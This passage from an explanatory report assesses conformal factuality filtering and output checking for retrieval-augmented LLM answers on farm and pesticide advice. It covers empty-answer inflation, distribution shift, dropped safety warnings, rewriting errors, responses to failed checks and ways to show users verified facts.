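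Later studies found that filtering removed much more content at strict settings. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to systems that search several times before answering. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But filtering kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

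Excluding the empty answers makes the method look much worse. In the set-up where only 9.7% of answers had any content, at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. Empty answers contain no claims, so at least 29% of the answers with content contained an unsupported one.

Part of this loss may come from the small samples. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. With a 95% target, that makes k 30, so the single worst answer sets the cut-off. A larger sample would probably preserve more. However, the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and judged whether the evidence supported those claims, so it may have missed some errors.

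The guarantee also depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that accuracy could fall below the target when they set the cut-off with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including such false claims in the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty. A team that changes its stitching model would therefore have to label new replies and recalibrate.

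Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across all questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it may fail for particular topics and describes a later extension that covers subgroups. A system could be nearly perfect on plant spacing and much worse on pesticides and still meet a 95% target, so pesticide questions need their own calibration.

The most serious drawback for safety advice is that removing a warning can only help an answer meet the target. If the filter removes the 14-day harvest interval as too uncertain but keeps the dose, the farmer gets the dose alone. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that treating claims independently fails when one relies on another. The filter in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) instead uses a graph of which claims depend on which. Such graphs are hard to obtain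 for ordinary text, but a fact store that keeps each dose with its conditions already contains the links. The filter could then remove a dose whenever it removed one of the dose's conditions.

### Does the guarantee survive the rewriting?

After filtering, a model usually merges the remaining claims into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano. The merging model does the same job as a stitching layer and can make the same errors.

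Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem can cover the merged text, but only if people judge that text during calibration. Since each cut-off produces a different text, this could mean reading many versions of every answer. Their less laborious method has people label each claim once, but it explicitly assumes that the merged text is true exactly when all the claims in it are true. A model breaks that assumption if it adds a claim, changes a dose or joins two true facts with a false "because".

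If merging introduces an error into a share ε of answers, the most that the team can promise is

1 − α − ε

With a 95% guarantee for the claims and the 8.9% error rate from the earlier illustration, the nominal guarantee for the finished text falls to about 86%. This figure is not a true guarantee because ε is only an estimate.

A service with verified facts could avoid this by calibrating its checker on finished replies. Experts would label a sample reply as good only if it added nothing false and included every required fact. The checker would score the same replies, and the system would send the verified facts unchanged whenever a new reply scored below the cut-off. With 1,000 labelled replies and a 1% limit on bad replies getting through, the team would choose the lowest cut-off for which no more than nine bad replies passed at that cut-off or any higher one. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof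 needs a fallback that always counts as correct, and they use an empty answer. Unchanged facts also count as correct if the standard is agreement with the store, and they are much more useful to a farmer. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would still repeat any error in the store.

### What to do when a reply fails

A failed reply leaves the system with four main options.

| Response | Delay and cost | Main risk |
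|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the reply | Another model call and another check | The model repeats the error or makes a new one |
| Repair the faulty statement | Very little if code restores a value, or a short model call if the wording must change | The correction does not fit the surrounding text |
| Send the verified facts unchanged | Almost none | The farmer does not understand them |
| Pass the question to a person | A wait, and about $1 per answer at Sturm and colleagues' figure | Nobody answers in time |

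Regenerating works best when failures are random. On the earlier assumptions, 23,000 of 100,000 replies would fail the first check, and about 5,000 of those would fail again after one retry. If the model always misreads a particular record, or the checker always rejects replies based on it, retrying wastes time. Repeated retries also favour errors the checker cannot detect, because replies with those errors eventually pass.

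Repairing an answer changes less of the text, but the system has to locate the error first. RAGTruth labels individual words, so developers can use it to train detectors that locate the faulty passage as well as flag the reply. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines how giving a system more ways to repair an answer affects how well the sources support it and how much of the original remains. Both measures are needed because deleting every doubtful sentence would count as a successful repair if only support were measured.

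For pesticide advice, code should replace a wrong number or product name with the correct one from the record, then run the whole check again. After any other failure, the system should retry once and, if that fails too, send the approved facts in the farmer's language. People should handle cases that rewriting cannot fix, such as two supplied facts that conflict or a question that the fact store does not cover. Singh and colleagues also think uncertain answers need to be flagged for experts. Sending experts all 23,000 failed replies would cost about $23,000 at a dollar each, and most of that would be spent reviewing false alarms.

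The check can require little computation. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, DeBERTa, a small entailment model, needs about a twenty-ninth of the computation of one call to gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. Checking nine facts in both directions would therefore take less computation than one call to the larger model. Chen and colleagues report a reduction of more than a hundredfold, perhaps because they queried the larger models several times per claim. In their tests, entailment models also matched or outperformed language models at scoring claims.

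Retries add more delay than the check does. Ravindran and colleagues' farm system took 11 seconds per answer, including any redrafting, which would be acceptable in a chat but awkward on a phone call.

### Letting the user see the facts or the doubts

Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the separate claims beside the merged text so that users can compare the two. A farmer who saw "0.5 ml per litre" in a box below a reply that recommended 5 ml might notice the discrepancy.

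Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give some reason to expect verified facts to help in checking the rewritten answer. They measured how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the accompanying explanations. Detection improved when explanations added information from outside the original answer, either from a fact-check or from a comparison with other attempts at the same question. Changing the style or matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve it. Verified facts are outside information, but a further explanation from the stitching model is not. In a small test with 19 students, explanations slightly lowered the share of correct judgments about maths answers, from 83.6% to 80.9%.

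No farmers took part in that study, and many would not compare two versions of the same advice. A text message also has no room for both. The most practical option may be a short box into which software copies only the product, dose and harvest interval from the record.

A system can also rewrite a claim to express uncertainty. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that makes claims less specific until the model is confident in them. "Harvest in about 110 days" might become "harvest in three to four months", which a farmer can still use for planning. But the same method would turn a dose of 0.5 ml into "a small amount", which is too vague to be false but dangerous to follow. It is therefore safer to withhold an unconfirmed dose than to make it less specific.
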